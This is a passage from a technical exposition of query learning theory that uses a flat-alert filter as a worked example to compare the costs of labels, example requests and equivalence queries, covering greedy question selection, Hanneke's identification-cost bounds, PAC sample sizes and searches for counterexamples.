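For membership queries alone, Hegedüs has a tighter bound. Bshouty, who credits the result to Moshkov, gives a short proof. If *E* is the extended teaching dimension, the learner needs at most about

*E* × log₂|*C*| / log₂ *E* + *E*

labels. For the intervals, this is about 2,970, compared with more than 19,000 from multiplying *E* by log₂|*C*|. The true number is 1,023.

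The proof uses a small threshold fraction, roughly log₂ *E* / *E*, which is about 1% for the intervals. If either answer about some item would remove at least that fraction of the version space, the learner asks about that item. Otherwise, for every item, more than 99% of the remaining concepts agree on the label. The learner then takes the majority label for each item and buys the labels that the spy would buy for this labelling, at most *E* of them. If every answer matches the majority, at most one concept is left. If any answer goes against the majority, it removes more than 99% of the version space, which is more than six halvings would remove. This reduction is large enough to justify buying up to *E* labels to get it. Moshkov also constructed classes for which this bound is the best possible, up to a constant factor.

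The theorem gives no upper limit when the class is infinite, because log₂|*C*| is then infinite. The lower bound still holds, but it can be far too low. If the mailbox never ended and the woman might want any set of alerts, someone who knew her answers would still need only one proposal. But the program would get the correct label of only one alert at a time, so no finite budget would be enough. In *Bounds in Query Learning*, Chase and Freitag (2020) treat as fundamental the problem of finding simple quantities that determine when a limited number of equivalence queries, with or without membership queries, is enough.

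## Choosing the next question by price

Hanneke's upper bound depends on there always being a question that removes enough concepts for each dollar of its price. A learner can find such a question without knowing the GIC, simply by comparing all the questions it could ask. Computer scientists call this the *greedy rule*, because the learner takes the best bargain available now and doesn't plan any further ahead:

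1. For each question, work out how many concepts the answer will remove from the version space.
2. Divide that number by the price.
3. Ask the question with the highest result.
4. Discard the concepts that the answer rules out, and repeat until one is left.

The learner doesn't know the answer in advance, so it can do the first step in two ways. It can use the *guaranteed reduction*, which is the number of concepts that the least helpful answer removes. If it knows how likely each concept is, it can instead use the *expected reduction*, which is the average number removed over the possible answers.

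### The rule on eight flats

In the example where the woman wants exactly one of eight flats, testing a flat costs $1 and is guaranteed to remove only that flat. An even split costs $*p* and removes half the flats. The table gives the guaranteed reduction per dollar.

| Flats left | Test at $1 | Split at $2 | Split at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
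| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

When a split costs $2, the program starts with a split. With four flats left, a test and a split are equally good value, and either choice brings the total to $5 in the worst case. When a split costs $3, the program splits once and then tests three times, for a total of $6. Each total equals the cost complexity for its split price, so no other plan has a better worst case.

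Choosing by expected reduction per dollar can lead to a different plan. If all eight flats are equally likely, a $1 test removes seven flats with probability 1/8 and one flat with probability 7/8, or 1.75 on average. A $3 split removes only 1.33 per dollar, so the program tests from the start. This plan has a higher worst-case cost than splitting first, but no plan has a lower average cost at these prices.

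### Four labels that cost more than one search

The rule can also overpay. Suppose the woman wants at most one of four flats, so there are five concepts, including "none". The four messages differ in length, and their labels cost $3, $4, $6 and $12. For $13, she will look through all four and name the flat she wants, or say she wants none.

The $13 question always identifies the correct concept. It removes four concepts, or 0.31 per dollar, but the $3 label is guaranteed to remove one, or 0.33 per dollar, so the program buys the label. If the teacher says no, the $4 label removes at least 0.25 per dollar, against 0.23 for the $13 question. After each further no, the next label, first at $6 and then at $12, is again slightly better than the $13 question. If she keeps saying no, the program pays $25 for something it could have had for $13. Using the expected reduction doesn't help, because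 the program buys the same labels in the same order. If the five concepts are equally likely, it pays $14.60 on average.

Hanneke shows that the guaranteed version of the rule never costs more than *H*(|*C*| − 1) times the cost complexity, because at every step the rule finds a question at least as good as the one in the lemma. For five concepts this factor is about 2.08, and here the program pays 1.92 times the minimum. With 1,024 flats and prices that rise in the same pattern, it could pay about 7.5 times the minimum.

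For a small class, the user can find the problem before the teacher answers any questions. The program can run the rule against each of the five possible targets and compare the highest total cost with that of an obvious alternative, such as asking the $13 question first.

### Guarantees for the average cost

Guillory and Bilmes analysed the expected-reduction version for questions with any prices and any number of possible answers, and for concepts with any known probabilities. Their aim is a low average cost. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, then the share of the probability that the question removes on average is

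1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

They call this the *shrinkage*, and their learner asks the question with the most shrinkage per unit of price. They prove that its average cost is at most

12 × *C*\* × ln(1/smallest prior),

where *C*\* is the lowest average cost that any plan can achieve and the smallest prior is the probability of the least likely concept. The prices don't appear in the factor at all, which Guillory and Bilmes describe as perhaps surprising.

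The proof first shows that if some plan has a low average cost, at least one question must remove a good share of the probability per dollar. The logarithm comes from the number of such questions needed to reduce the remaining probability to that of the least likely concept. The argument fails when one concept holds more than half the probability, because most questions then remove little on average. For that case, Guillory and Bilmes measure how quickly the learner eliminates the other concepts.

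A very unlikely concept makes this bound weak. Their second variant therefore raises the tiniest probabilities before applying the same rule. It adds a small amount to any probability below

lowest price / (highest price × *n*³),

where *n* is the number of concepts, and takes the difference from a more likely concept. With eight flats and prices of $1 and $3, this threshold is 1/1,536. The change is small enough that no sensible plan's average cost falls by more than half or rises by more than half. The bound becomes

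108 × *C*\* × ln(*n* × highest price / lowest price),

which depends on the prices but no longer on the prior.

For eight equally likely flats with splits at $3, the first bound limits the rule's average cost to about 25 times the lowest possible, and the second to about 343 times. If the program gives one flat a one-in-a-million chance, only the first factor changes, rising to about 166. If the flats are equally likely but a split costs $3,000, only the second changes, rising to about 1,089. The rule achieves the lowest average cost when splits are $3, so these bounds are much too loose to set a budget, but they are useful because they hold for every possible set of questions.

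Guillory and Bilmes left open whether a method could have a logarithmic bound that depends on neither the prior nor the prices, and other researchers later found such methods. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (2025) gives a greedy rule with a factor of 8 ln *n*, or about 17 for eight flats. This rule uses the expected number of concepts eliminated, so an unlikely concept counts as much as a likely one.

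The guarantees of Guillory and Bilmes don't cover requests for examples because these requests don't fit their model. They considered assuming that the teacher picks a valid answer at random, but then the same concept could remain possible on several branches of the plan, which would invalidate the proof. The guaranteed-reduction version avoids this problem.

### Why the cheapest plan may be out of reach

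Finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard even when every question costs the same, so a practical program has to approximate it. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) recounts that, with equal prices, the greedy rule's worst-case cost is within a factor of order log *n* of the optimum, which is the best order that any fast method can guarantee unless P = NP. Guillory and Bilmes cite a similar hardness result for the average cost, which holds even for yes-or-no questions if the concepts have unequal probabilities.

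The cost complexity does not account for this difficulty, since it includes only what the learner pays the teacher. If the cost complexity is $28, then some plan never costs more than $28, but a real program may not be able to find that plan. No learner can guarantee a lower total, however fast its computer. Because $28 may be too small a budget for a real program, it is safer to budget for the worst-case cost of a rule the program can run.

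The program can apply the greedy rule just by counting. To choose the first label in the mailbox, it checks 1,024 alerts against each of the 524,800 intervals. That makes about 537 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. But if the program may split 1,024 flats into any two parts, there are 2¹⁰²³ − 1 possible splits, too many to compare. Guillory and Bilmes show that it doesn't have to find the best question. If each question it asks is at least half as good per dollar as the best one, the factor of 12 in their first bound becomes 24.

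*Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (Ye, Amin and Özdağlar, 2026) shows a similar gap between what is sufficient and what a computer can find. A planner has to choose the cheapest option, such as a delivery route, without knowing all the costs. Earlier work had identified exactly which measurements always determine the best choice. Ye and colleagues prove that even computing the minimum number of such measurements is NP-hard. Under mild conditions, however, they can quickly find enough measurements for one particular set of costs, and never more than that minimum.

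### Bits per second

Many practical systems measure the value of a question in *bits*. A yes-or-no question is worth one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one answer is more likely than the other. This differs slightly from counting the concepts removed. With eight equally likely flats, an even split is worth one bit and a test about 0.54. If a split costs $2, the test offers more bits per dollar, so the program tests from the start. It can then pay as much as $7, while the guaranteed-reduction rule never pays more than $5. It also pays $4.38 on average, slightly more than the $4.25 that is possible.

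In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose the next question by dividing the bits of information they expect from an answer by the time they expect it to take. Their program learns which words people consider positive or negative. It can ask a person to label one word, to pick the most positive (or most negative) word from a list and label it, or to rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. With four words, a pick has eight possible answers and can give at most three bits, while a ranking has 120 and can give at most 6.9.

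To estimate the prices, they timed people recruited online on lists of two to eight words. After attention checks, they had data from 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. Their fitted times for a list of *n* words, in seconds, were

picking: 4.01 + 0.63*n*

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41*n*.

They then tested the learning program on simulated people, whose answers they generated from existing human ratings of the words. The table combines their times with the number of answers the program needed to reach 75% accuracy when it chose the words itself.

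| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs far fewer answers than picking but takes four minutes longer overall, even though it is predicted to yield more bits per second for lists of every length. The question with the best predicted rate therefore isn't always the quickest way to reach a given accuracy. The time difference is small, though, and comes from averages over only ten simulated runs.

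According to the fitted times, the best question is to rank ten words, which would take about 44 seconds. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that choosing questions by their rate reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with asking only for well-chosen labels. However, they timed nobody on lists of more than eight words.

### Asking for the class or checking a guess

*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning* (Huang, Yang and Fu, 2025) lets a program choose between asking for an item's class and asking a yes-or-no question. For handwritten digits, it can ask "What digit is this?" for a price of 1. Its yes-or-no questions can ask whether an image is a 7, whether all of several images are 7s, or whether any of them is. In the paper's five experiments, yes-or-no questions cost between 0.18 and 0.25.

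Their program scores each question by dividing the bits it expects from the answer by the price to the power of 2/3, rather than by the price itself. They chose this exponent because it worked well in simulations. It lowers the scores of cheap questions relative to expensive ones, which matters at the start. If the program has no idea which of the ten digits an image shows, asking for the digit is worth 3.32 bits. Asking whether any of five images is a 7 is worth about 0.98 bits and costs 0.24. Dividing by the price would give the yes-or-no question a score of 4.1, and the program would ask it first. With the exponent, its score is only about 2.5, so the program asks for the digit.

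The preference changes as the program learns. Suppose it gives an image a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 45% chance of being a 7. Asking for the digit is now worth less than 1.4 bits. Asking "Is it a 1?" is worth one bit, and at a price of 0.23 it scores about 2.7.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, the program started with 20 labelled images and a budget of 90. It came close to the accuracy of a model trained on 1,000 labelled images, which was above 95%. The advantage was smaller on animal photos. After 500 class labels and a further budget of 450, the program classified 93.6% of new photos correctly, compared with 92.7% for a similar learner that asked only for class labels.

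The simulations in these experiments took answers from datasets with known labels and used prices supplied as inputs. A low price for checking several items at once makes sense in one of Huang and colleagues' examples, where a laboratory mixes samples from several patients and runs a single test. But a person asked whether any of five photos shows a cat may need to look at all five, and could easily take longer than someone naming the animal in one photo.

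### Wrong probabilities and wrong prices

Suppose the program assigns probability 1/2 to the woman wanting the first of the eight flats, 1/4 to the second, and so on, with the last two equally likely. With splits at $2, the program tests the flats in that order under the expected-reduction rule, at an expected cost of about $1.98. If all eight flats are actually equally likely, the cost is $4.38 on average and $7 in the worst case. The program still finds the right flat because it gave every flat some chance. It would have excluded any flat with probability zero before asking anything.

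Over many searches, the user would notice that the bills are more than twice as high as predicted, and that the first flat is right in about one search in eight instead of one in two. If a program gives a probability for every answer, the user can easily check its probabilities, because about 90% of the questions it gave a 90% chance of a yes should get a yes. The guaranteed-reduction rule doesn't use probabilities, so it can't go wrong in this way.

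Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much poor probabilities hurt their program by comparing it with an "ideal" version. The ideal version also had the predictions of a model trained on far more data, which they treated as the true probabilities. It learned faster at first, but on the first two datasets the ordinary program caught up after spending about 80 and 120 respectively, so the harm from its early mistakes wore off as more answers came in. They also tried excluding items that were too similar to ones the program had already asked about. This made little difference to their own program but helped learners that asked only for classes.

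Errors in the prices can affect which question the program picks only if they change the questions' relative prices. If every answer takes 50% longer than expected, the program still asks the same questions, but its budget runs out sooner. If some estimates are up to 20% too high and others up to 20% too low, the chosen question is still at least two-thirds as good per dollar as the best one. Guillory and Bilmes's result for approximate choices then applies, and the factor in their first bound rises from 12 to 18.

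Larger errors in the prices can change which type of question the program chooses. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used a different set of response times, the best choice changed from ranking ten words to picking from two. List length explained only 11% of the variation in picking times and 37% in ranking times, so one slow answer isn't evidence of a wrong price. A single ranking typically differed from the fitted time by about 11 seconds, but the average of 25 rankings by different people should be within about 4 or 5 seconds of it. If that average is 25 seconds for four words instead of the fitted 17, the user should correct the price before the program chooses its next question.

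## Paying only for an approximately correct answer

A binary search over the 1,024 alerts takes eleven labels if the program has to find the exact cutoff. If it may misjudge 1% of the alerts, it can stop after six. At most 17 cutoffs are then left, and if the program picks the middle one, it will misjudge at most eight alerts. The other five labels would take more of the woman's time and probably improve the filter too little for her to notice.

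Exact learning can also be impossible on any finite budget, for example if her maximum rent could be any amount, including any fraction of a cent. But the program only needs to be right about nearly all the flats the agency sends. Hanneke's 2006 paper also bounds the cost of PAC learning, which allows an error rate of up to ε and a failure probability of up to δ.

### Questions about a pool

In the PAC version of the model, the learner first draws a pool of unlabelled items, which cost nothing. Every question must be about items in the pool. The program can ask whether the woman wants a particular flat in the pool, or give her a subset of the pool and ask for any flat in it that she wants. It can't ask about a flat it has made up or about her requirements in general.

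The price of a question may depend on the pool, but adding irrelevant items must never raise it. If the teacher charges $10 to look for a wanted flat among 50 listings, she can't charge more to search the same 50 when the pool holds 5,000. The learner therefore never loses by drawing too many items, since it can ignore the extra ones.

A larger pool of unlabelled items can even reduce the number of labels needed. Dasgupta constructs a case in which labelling most items rules out candidate rules one at a time, but labelling a rare kind of item rules out half of those remaining. If one item in 10,000 is rare, the learner may have to draw tens of thousands of unlabelled items to find one it can use, but after that it needs only about log(1/ε) labels instead of 1/ε.

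Restricting questions to the pool can also greatly increase the number of labels needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* illustrates this with rules that draw a straight line across a plane and label everything on one side 1. If the items in the pool lie along a curve, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The learner may then have to check the items one by one, which takes on the order of 1/ε labels. If it could invent items away from the curve, it could search by halving and would need only about log(1/ε) labels. For intervals, inventing items doesn't help, because a very short interval could lie anywhere.

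### From a labelled pool to a rule

Hanneke's upper bound comes from a method that combines exact learning with ordinary learning from examples:

1. Draw *m* unlabelled items, where *m* is large enough for an ordinary learner to succeed if it had all *m* labels.
2. Work out every way in which the concept class can label these items, and keep one concept for each.
3. Use exact learning to find out which of these labellings is the target's.
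4. Give all *m* items and their labels to the ordinary learner, and use the rule it returns.

The target may not be among the concepts kept in step 2. If the woman's maximum rent is $1,203.50, the program may have kept a limit of $1,200 instead, because no flat in the pool has a rent between the two. This doesn't affect step 3, because every question is about the pool and the same flats in it fall within both limits, so any truthful answer for one limit is also truthful for the other. The answers can therefore be treated as coming from a "ghost teacher" whose limit is $1,200.

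The ordinary learner in step 4 receives a random sample with correct labels, exactly as if the woman had gone through all *m* flats, so its usual guarantee applies even though the program bought only some of the labels and deduced the rest. If the program gave the learner only the flats it had asked about, the guarantee would fail, because those flats cluster around the limits and aren't a random sample.

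The total cost is at most

GIC(*C*, *c*, *m*) × *d* × log₂(*em*/*d*),

where *C* is the concept class, *c* gives the prices, *d* is the VC dimension and *e* is about 2.718. GIC(*C*, *c*, *m*) is the General Identification Cost for the most expensive pool of *m* items, or what the spy with the answer sheet would have to pay there.

The other two factors replace log₂|*C*| in the bound for exact learning. The program now has to distinguish only the different ways the concepts label the pool, rather than all the concepts themselves. Sauer's lemma limits the number of these labellings to (*em*/*d*)*ᵈ* when *m* is at least *d*, and the base-2 logarithm of this limit is *d* log₂(*em*/*d*). The bound is therefore finite even for an infinite class, as long as *d* and the GIC are finite.

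In the earlier example of a minimum floor area, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the program needed a pool of 299 alerts and nine labels, which cost $9. The GIC for cutoffs is $2 and *d* = 1, so the bound is 2 × log₂(299*e*), or about $19.

A pool ten times as large raises the logarithm by only about 3.3, so high accuracy is cheap as long as the GIC doesn't grow with the pool. But for intervals learned from labels alone, the spy has to buy labels for nearly the whole pool. The bound then exceeds the price of labelling every flat, so it is useless.

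### Classes closed under intersection

Requests for examples can keep the GIC small for a large family of classes, called *intersection-closed*. In such a class, the items that any two concepts share also form a concept in the class. Intervals have this property because the overlap of two intervals is either an interval or empty, and the class includes the rule that she wants nothing. Rules with two separate ranges don't have it, because two such rules can overlap in three ranges.

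In an intersection-closed class, any set of items contained in some concept has a smallest concept containing it, called its *closure*. For intervals, the closure runs from the smallest item in the set to the largest, so those two items determine it. Auer and Ortner, in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, recount the proof that at most *d* items are needed to determine any closure, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. If no item can be dropped from a set without shrinking the closure, then for each item some concept contains all the others but not that one. Intersecting these concepts produces every possible labelling of the set, so the set has at most *d* items by the definition of the VC dimension.

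This leads to a simple limit on what the spy pays. Let μ be the price of a label and κ the price of a request for a positive example. We can assume that μ is no higher than κ, because asking for a wanted flat in a set of one flat is just another way of asking for its label. Then, whatever the size of the pool,

GIC ≤ κ + μ*d*.

To see why, suppose the teacher has filled in a sheet, and the spy looks at which items have the label 1.

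If no concept in the class produces exactly these labels, the spy can prove it with at most *d* + 1 of them. Either some group of at most *d* + 1 items labelled 1 doesn't fit inside any concept, or some group of at most *d* items labelled 1 has a closure that includes an item labelled 0. These labels cost at most μ(*d* + 1), which is within the limit because μ ≤ κ.

If some concept does produce these labels, the spy buys the answer to a request for a positive example among the items labelled 0. If the sheet's answer is an item, he also buys that item's label, which contradicts the answer, and he has finished after paying κ + μ. If the answer is that there is none, he buys the labels of the at most *d* items that determine the closure of the 1s. Every remaining concept must then contain all the items labelled 1 and none of the others, so only one labelling of the pool is left, and he has paid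 at most κ + μ*d*.

### Five features with two limits each

Suppose the woman sets a minimum and a maximum for each of five features: floor area, rent, distance from the station, storey and year of construction. Her rule is then a five-dimensional box. Boxes are intersection-closed, and their VC dimension is ten, one for each limit. If a label costs $1 and a request for an example costs $10, the GIC is at most $10 + 10 × $1 = $20.

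The total also depends on *m*. For classes with *d* of at least 10, Auer and Ortner prove that the *closure algorithm*, which returns the smallest concept containing all the positive examples, needs no more random labelled examples than the larger of

(16/ε) × *d* ln *d* and (6/ε) × ln(7/δ).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives a pool of 36,842 flats. The logarithm log₂(*em*/*d*) is then about 13.3, so the total cost is at most 20 × 10 × 13.3, or about $2,660. If the program may misjudge only one flat in a million, the pool grows to 368 million flats, but this limit just doubles, to about $5,320.

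A plan designed for boxes does better. The program first asks for any wanted flat in the pool. To find the largest one she wants, it asks for a wanted flat above some floor area, then raises or lowers that area depending on the answer. It searches for the other nine limits in the same way. In the pool of 36,842, each search takes at most 16 requests, so the program pays at most $1,610. In the pool of 368 million, it pays at most $2,910.

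But these figures assume that a request still costs $10 when the pool holds 368 million flats. Naming one wanted flat may be easy in a pool of any size, because the woman can stop at the first one she sees or remembers. Truthfully answering "none" is much harder, because she has to know about every flat in the set. Both the proof of the limit on the GIC and the search for each limit depend on that answer. If she answers "none" after a quick look and is wrong, the program will cut off part of her box.

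### What any learner must pay

The GIC is a lower bound on the cost of exact learning, but a PAC learner can sometimes pay less. Suppose the pool contains 100 different flats, all equally common in the agency's stream, and the woman wants exactly one of them. The program can buy only $1 labels and must get the error rate below 1%. Proposing any wrong flat gives an error rate of 2%, and proposing that she wants none of them gives exactly 1%, so the program has to find the right flat.

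The GIC is $99. If δ = 0.05, the program can instead check 94 flats in random order and, if it hasn't found hers, guess one of the other six. The checks find her flat with probability 94%, and the guess adds another 1%, so the program reaches the required 95% and has paid at most $94. If δ = 0.5, it can stop after 49 labels, which cost about half the GIC. It needs all 99 labels only when δ is below 1%.

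Hanneke's lower bound therefore uses the *General Partial Identification Cost* (GPIC), which lets the spy stop earlier. We choose *N* concepts from the class such that any two disagree on more than 2ε of the stream. The spy has to buy answers until at most δ*N* + 1 of these concepts remain. In the example with 100 flats and δ = 0.05, he can stop when six are left, so the GPIC is $94, the same amount the program paid.

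The argument resembles the one for exact learning. Suppose the learner's budget is below the GPIC. The teacher picks one of the *N* concepts at random and answers from the spy's most expensive sheet whenever the sheet's answer is valid for her concept. When the learner runs out of money, more than δ*N* + 1 concepts still fit the answers on the sheet. If her concept is any of these, the learner receives the same answers and returns the same rule. Because the concepts are more than 2ε apart, this rule can be within ε of at most one of them. It therefore fails for more than δ*N* of the *N* concepts, so the probability of failure is above δ.

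We can use the GPIC to compare a program that buys only labels with one that can also request examples. Boxes include rules that accept a single flat, so we can use the same construction with about 1/ε flats that differ only in size. When ε = 0.01, we can use 99 equally common flats, and a program that buys only labels needs at least 94 of them. When ε is one in a million, it needs about 950,000 labels. A program that can also request examples finds the accepted flat with one $10 request in either case.

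For one error in a million, the guarantee of $5,320 is less than 1% of what labels alone can cost. For ε = 0.01, the guarantee doesn't show whether requests save money, because $99 is enough to label all the flats in this stream. On streams of this kind, the guarantee for boxes is lower than the cost of labels alone only when ε is less than about 0.00025. The higher the price of a request, the more accuracy the user must want before the request is worth paying for. But even at $3,500 per request, the guarantee for one error in a million is lower than $950,000.

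Whether a class has this problem with labels depends on its *star number*, as Hanneke and Yang showed in 2015, according to *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. The star number is the size of the largest group of items for which the class can change one particular concept's label on any single item without changing its labels on the others. If an infinite class has a finite star number, the number of labels needed from a pool grows like log(1/ε). If the star number is infinite, some streams require on the order of 1/ε labels. Boxes have an infinite star number because we can start from a rule that accepts nothing and make it accept any single flat in a row of flats. Thresholds have a star number of 2, which is why binary search always works for them.

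### Warmuth's conjecture about the sample size

When Hanneke wrote the 2006 paper, nobody knew how many random labelled examples PAC learning needs in general. The best-known upper bound was of the order

(*d* log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε,

while the best lower bound lacked the factor log(1/ε). In 2004, Manfred Warmuth conjectured that the lower bound was correct for every class and that an existing method, the *one-inclusion graph algorithm*, achieved it. The 2006 paper cites this as an open problem.

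Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that Warmuth was right about the sample size. Building on work by Hans Simon, he trained many rules on overlapping parts of the sample and labelled each new item by majority vote. Suppose one rule mislabels 2% of flats. A thousand fresh examples will include about 20 flats of the kind it mislabels, so another rule trained on that thousand will probably get most such flats right. The two rules will therefore seldom make the same mistake, and the majority vote can be wrong only where many rules are wrong at once.

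The vote can require a lot of computation. Hanneke's vote uses about *m*^0.79 rules for *m* examples, or roughly 1,480 rules for 10,000 examples, according to *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025). Larsen later showed that *bagging*, a standard technique that trains each rule on a random resample of the data, is also optimal. With δ = 0.05, bagging needs about 232 rules for 10,000 examples.

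Warmuth's claim about the algorithm is false, at least if it means that every valid version is optimal. To label a new item, the algorithm considers the labellings of the sample and the new item together that fit the known labels. If these allow both labels for the new item, it chooses between them according to a plan fixed in advance. Many plans meet the standard condition for a low average error, but Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) showed in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* that some of them occasionally fail very badly.

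To illustrate their proof, suppose a woman might want one of 1,000 alerts but in fact wants none. The program has seen 500 different alerts, all unwanted. Aden-Ali and colleagues construct a valid plan that, for at least one in 1,001 of the possible samples, predicts that she wants every alert she hasn't labelled, and so is wrong about half the mailbox. These failures add only about 0.05 percentage points to the average error, but they are far too frequent for an optimal guarantee at small δ. A valid plan can make only a limited number of such mistakes on any group of 501 alerts, so Aden-Ali and colleagues use an error-correcting code to choose bad samples that never share a group.

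For intersection-closed classes, the closure algorithm corresponds to one particular plan, which doesn't have this weakness. *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Darnstädt, 2014) proves that the algorithm achieves the optimal order for every such class. The proof uses the fact that the algorithm errs only by rejecting items it should accept. Auer and Ortner show that some other methods that fit all the examples need the extra log(1/ε) for certain intersection-closed classes, so it matters that the program returns the smallest box rather than just any box that fits.

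These results change the cost bound very little when the GIC doesn't depend on the pool, because *m* then appears only inside a logarithm. For classes that include boxes, Auer and Ortner have a sharper sample size,

*m* = (*e*/ε) × (*d* + ln(1/δ)).

| Boxes with five features, δ = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, earlier sample size | 36,842 flats | 368 million flats |
| Limit on total cost | $2,660 | $5,320 |
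| Pool, sharper sample size | 3,533 flats | 35 million flats |
| Limit on total cost | $1,980 | $4,640 |

The pool shrinks by more than 90%, but the limit on the cost falls by only about $680 in both columns. A bound of optimal order doesn't guarantee a smaller pool. The constants in Darnstädt's proof give a pool of more than 350,000 flats for ε = 0.01, which would raise the limit to about $3,310. If the GIC grows with the pool, as it does for intervals when the program can buy only labels, a smaller pool saves much more.

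For classes that aren't intersection-closed, the rule that Hanneke's 2015 method returns may lie outside the concept class, just as a majority vote among boxes usually isn't a box. The 2006 paper requires the learner to return a concept from the class, and Høgsgaard notes that for some classes, any learner with this restriction still needs the factor log(1/ε). The optimal sample size can therefore replace the old one in the cost bound for every class only if the learner may return a rule outside the class.

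### When no rule in the class is right

The method assumes that some concept in the class labels the pool correctly. Suppose the woman wants alerts 100 and above, except alert 512, because that flat is over a nightclub. The best cutoff, 100, is wrong about only one alert in 1,024. But the binary search starts with alert 512, and when she says she doesn't want it, the program rules out every cutoff up to 512. Her later answers all fit a cutoff of 513, so the program chooses 513 and discards 412 alerts she wanted, with nothing in her answers to reveal the mistake.

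When no rule in the concept class fits perfectly, a learner can only aim for an error rate close to that of the best rule, and it can't discard a rule because of a single answer. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) gives bounds for learners that ask for examples with a chosen label in this setting. The saving over asking for labels is smaller than when some rule is right, but it is available for every concept class, while the saving from choosing which items to label depends on the concept class.

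These bounds count queries, so if every query costs κ, we can multiply them by κ to bound the total cost. But the result doesn't show when the learner should buy a cheaper label instead. The GIC does show this when some concept in the class is correct.

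## Deciding which question types are worth their price

A type of question is worth buying if it saves the learner more than it costs. To find the highest price worth paying, we work out the total cost without the question and the total cost with it, and solve for the price at which the two are equal. Suppose the learner pays *A* without the question. With it, the learner pays *B* for everything else and asks the new question *k* times. The break-even price is then

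(*A* − *B*) / *k*.

Finding an interval among 1,024 alerts costs $1,023 with labels alone. Requesting one wanted alert reduces the cost of labels to $18, so the request is worth up to $1,005.

When we only have bounds on these costs, as for many classes, *A* should be the least the learner could pay without the question, and *B* and *k* should be the most it could need with the question. The question is then certainly worth buying below the resulting price, and may still be worth buying above it.

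### Equivalence queries and the price of certainty

Equivalence queries are most useful together with membership queries. The standard example is learning a *finite automaton*, a rule that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. A lock that opens for one sequence of ten 0s and 1s is an automaton with 12 states: 11 for the number of correct digits so far, from zero to ten, and one for any mistake.

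Angluin proved in 1987 that a learner with both types of query can identify any automaton with *n* states using at most *n* equivalence queries and a number of membership queries that is polynomial in *n* and the length of the longest counterexample. Neither type alone is enough to learn every automaton with polynomially many queries. A learner with only membership queries can need 1,023 tries to find the lock's code, even if it knows that exactly one code works, and every extra digit roughly doubles that number. If the learner has only equivalence queries, the teacher can keep choosing counterexamples that rule out very few automata, and Angluin later proved that no polynomial number of these queries is always enough.

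An equivalence query, which asks the teacher to check a whole automaton, is usually the most expensive type of question. If the learner can tolerate some errors, it can replace each equivalence query with labels on random strings. Learning an automaton with 12 states takes at most 12 proposals. For an error rate of at most 1% and an overall failure risk of 5%, 546 random strings per proposal are enough, because a proposal with a higher error rate would pass all 546 tests less than once in 240 times, which keeps the total risk over 12 proposals below 5%. If a label costs $1, an equivalence query is therefore worth at most $546. For an error rate of one in a million, it is worth at most about $5.5 million.

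These prices apply when the user cares only about the error rate. The proposal that no code opens the lock is wrong on one in 1,024 random ten-digit codes. This meets the 1% standard, and the proposal passes all 546 tests about 59% of the time. When it does, the learner has an acceptable rule but still can't open the lock.

### Searching for a counterexample

The teacher may answer an equivalence query with a counterexample that reveals very little. If the program proposes alerts 100 to 200 and the woman wants 100 to 300, she can object with alert 201. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), instead lets the program ask for an item that every rule in the version space gets wrong. They call this a *search* because the person can look for such an item anywhere and with any tools. Their example is an editor hunting for hate speech that a filter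 let through.

They designed their method for cases where a search costs much more than a label. The program starts with the simplest class, here the single rule that she wants nothing, and asks for a search. If the search finds a counterexample, the class is too simple, so the program moves to a richer one, such as single ranges. It then uses labels to settle most of the disagreements between the remaining rules before it searches again. If a search finds nothing, the program lowers the error rate it tolerates and continues until it reaches ε. For a woman who wants *k* separate ranges, it needs about *k* + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about nine for two ranges and ε = 0.01.

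The matching bound on the number of labels leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give a break-even price, but we can calculate one for a small case. Suppose she wants at most two separate ranges among the 1,024 alerts. Labels alone can cost $1,024, as they can for a single range. With searches, the program first asks for any wanted alert, then uses at most 19 labels to find a change from wanted to unwanted on each side of it. It then asks for a counterexample to this single range. If there is one, it is either a wanted alert outside the range or an unwanted alert inside it, and either way the program needs at most 19 more labels to find the two remaining changes. The total is at most two searches and 38 labels, so a search is worth up to (1,024 − 38)/2 = $493.

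The program always learns at least as much from a search as from a label. To find out whether she wants alert 512, it can ask for a counterexample to all the rules under which she would want it. A counterexample exists exactly when she doesn't want the alert, and it rules out all of those rules. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a learner doesn't need labels if searches cost less.

### Requests for examples when some labels are wrong

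*Robust Interactive Learning* extends the positive example query to any number of classes and calls this a *class-conditional query*. An expert might look through about a hundred thumbnails for a picture of a house, which is much quicker than labelling them all. If every label is correct and some rule in the hypothesis class fits them, on the order of *d* log(1/ε) such queries are enough, where *d* is the VC dimension when there are two classes.

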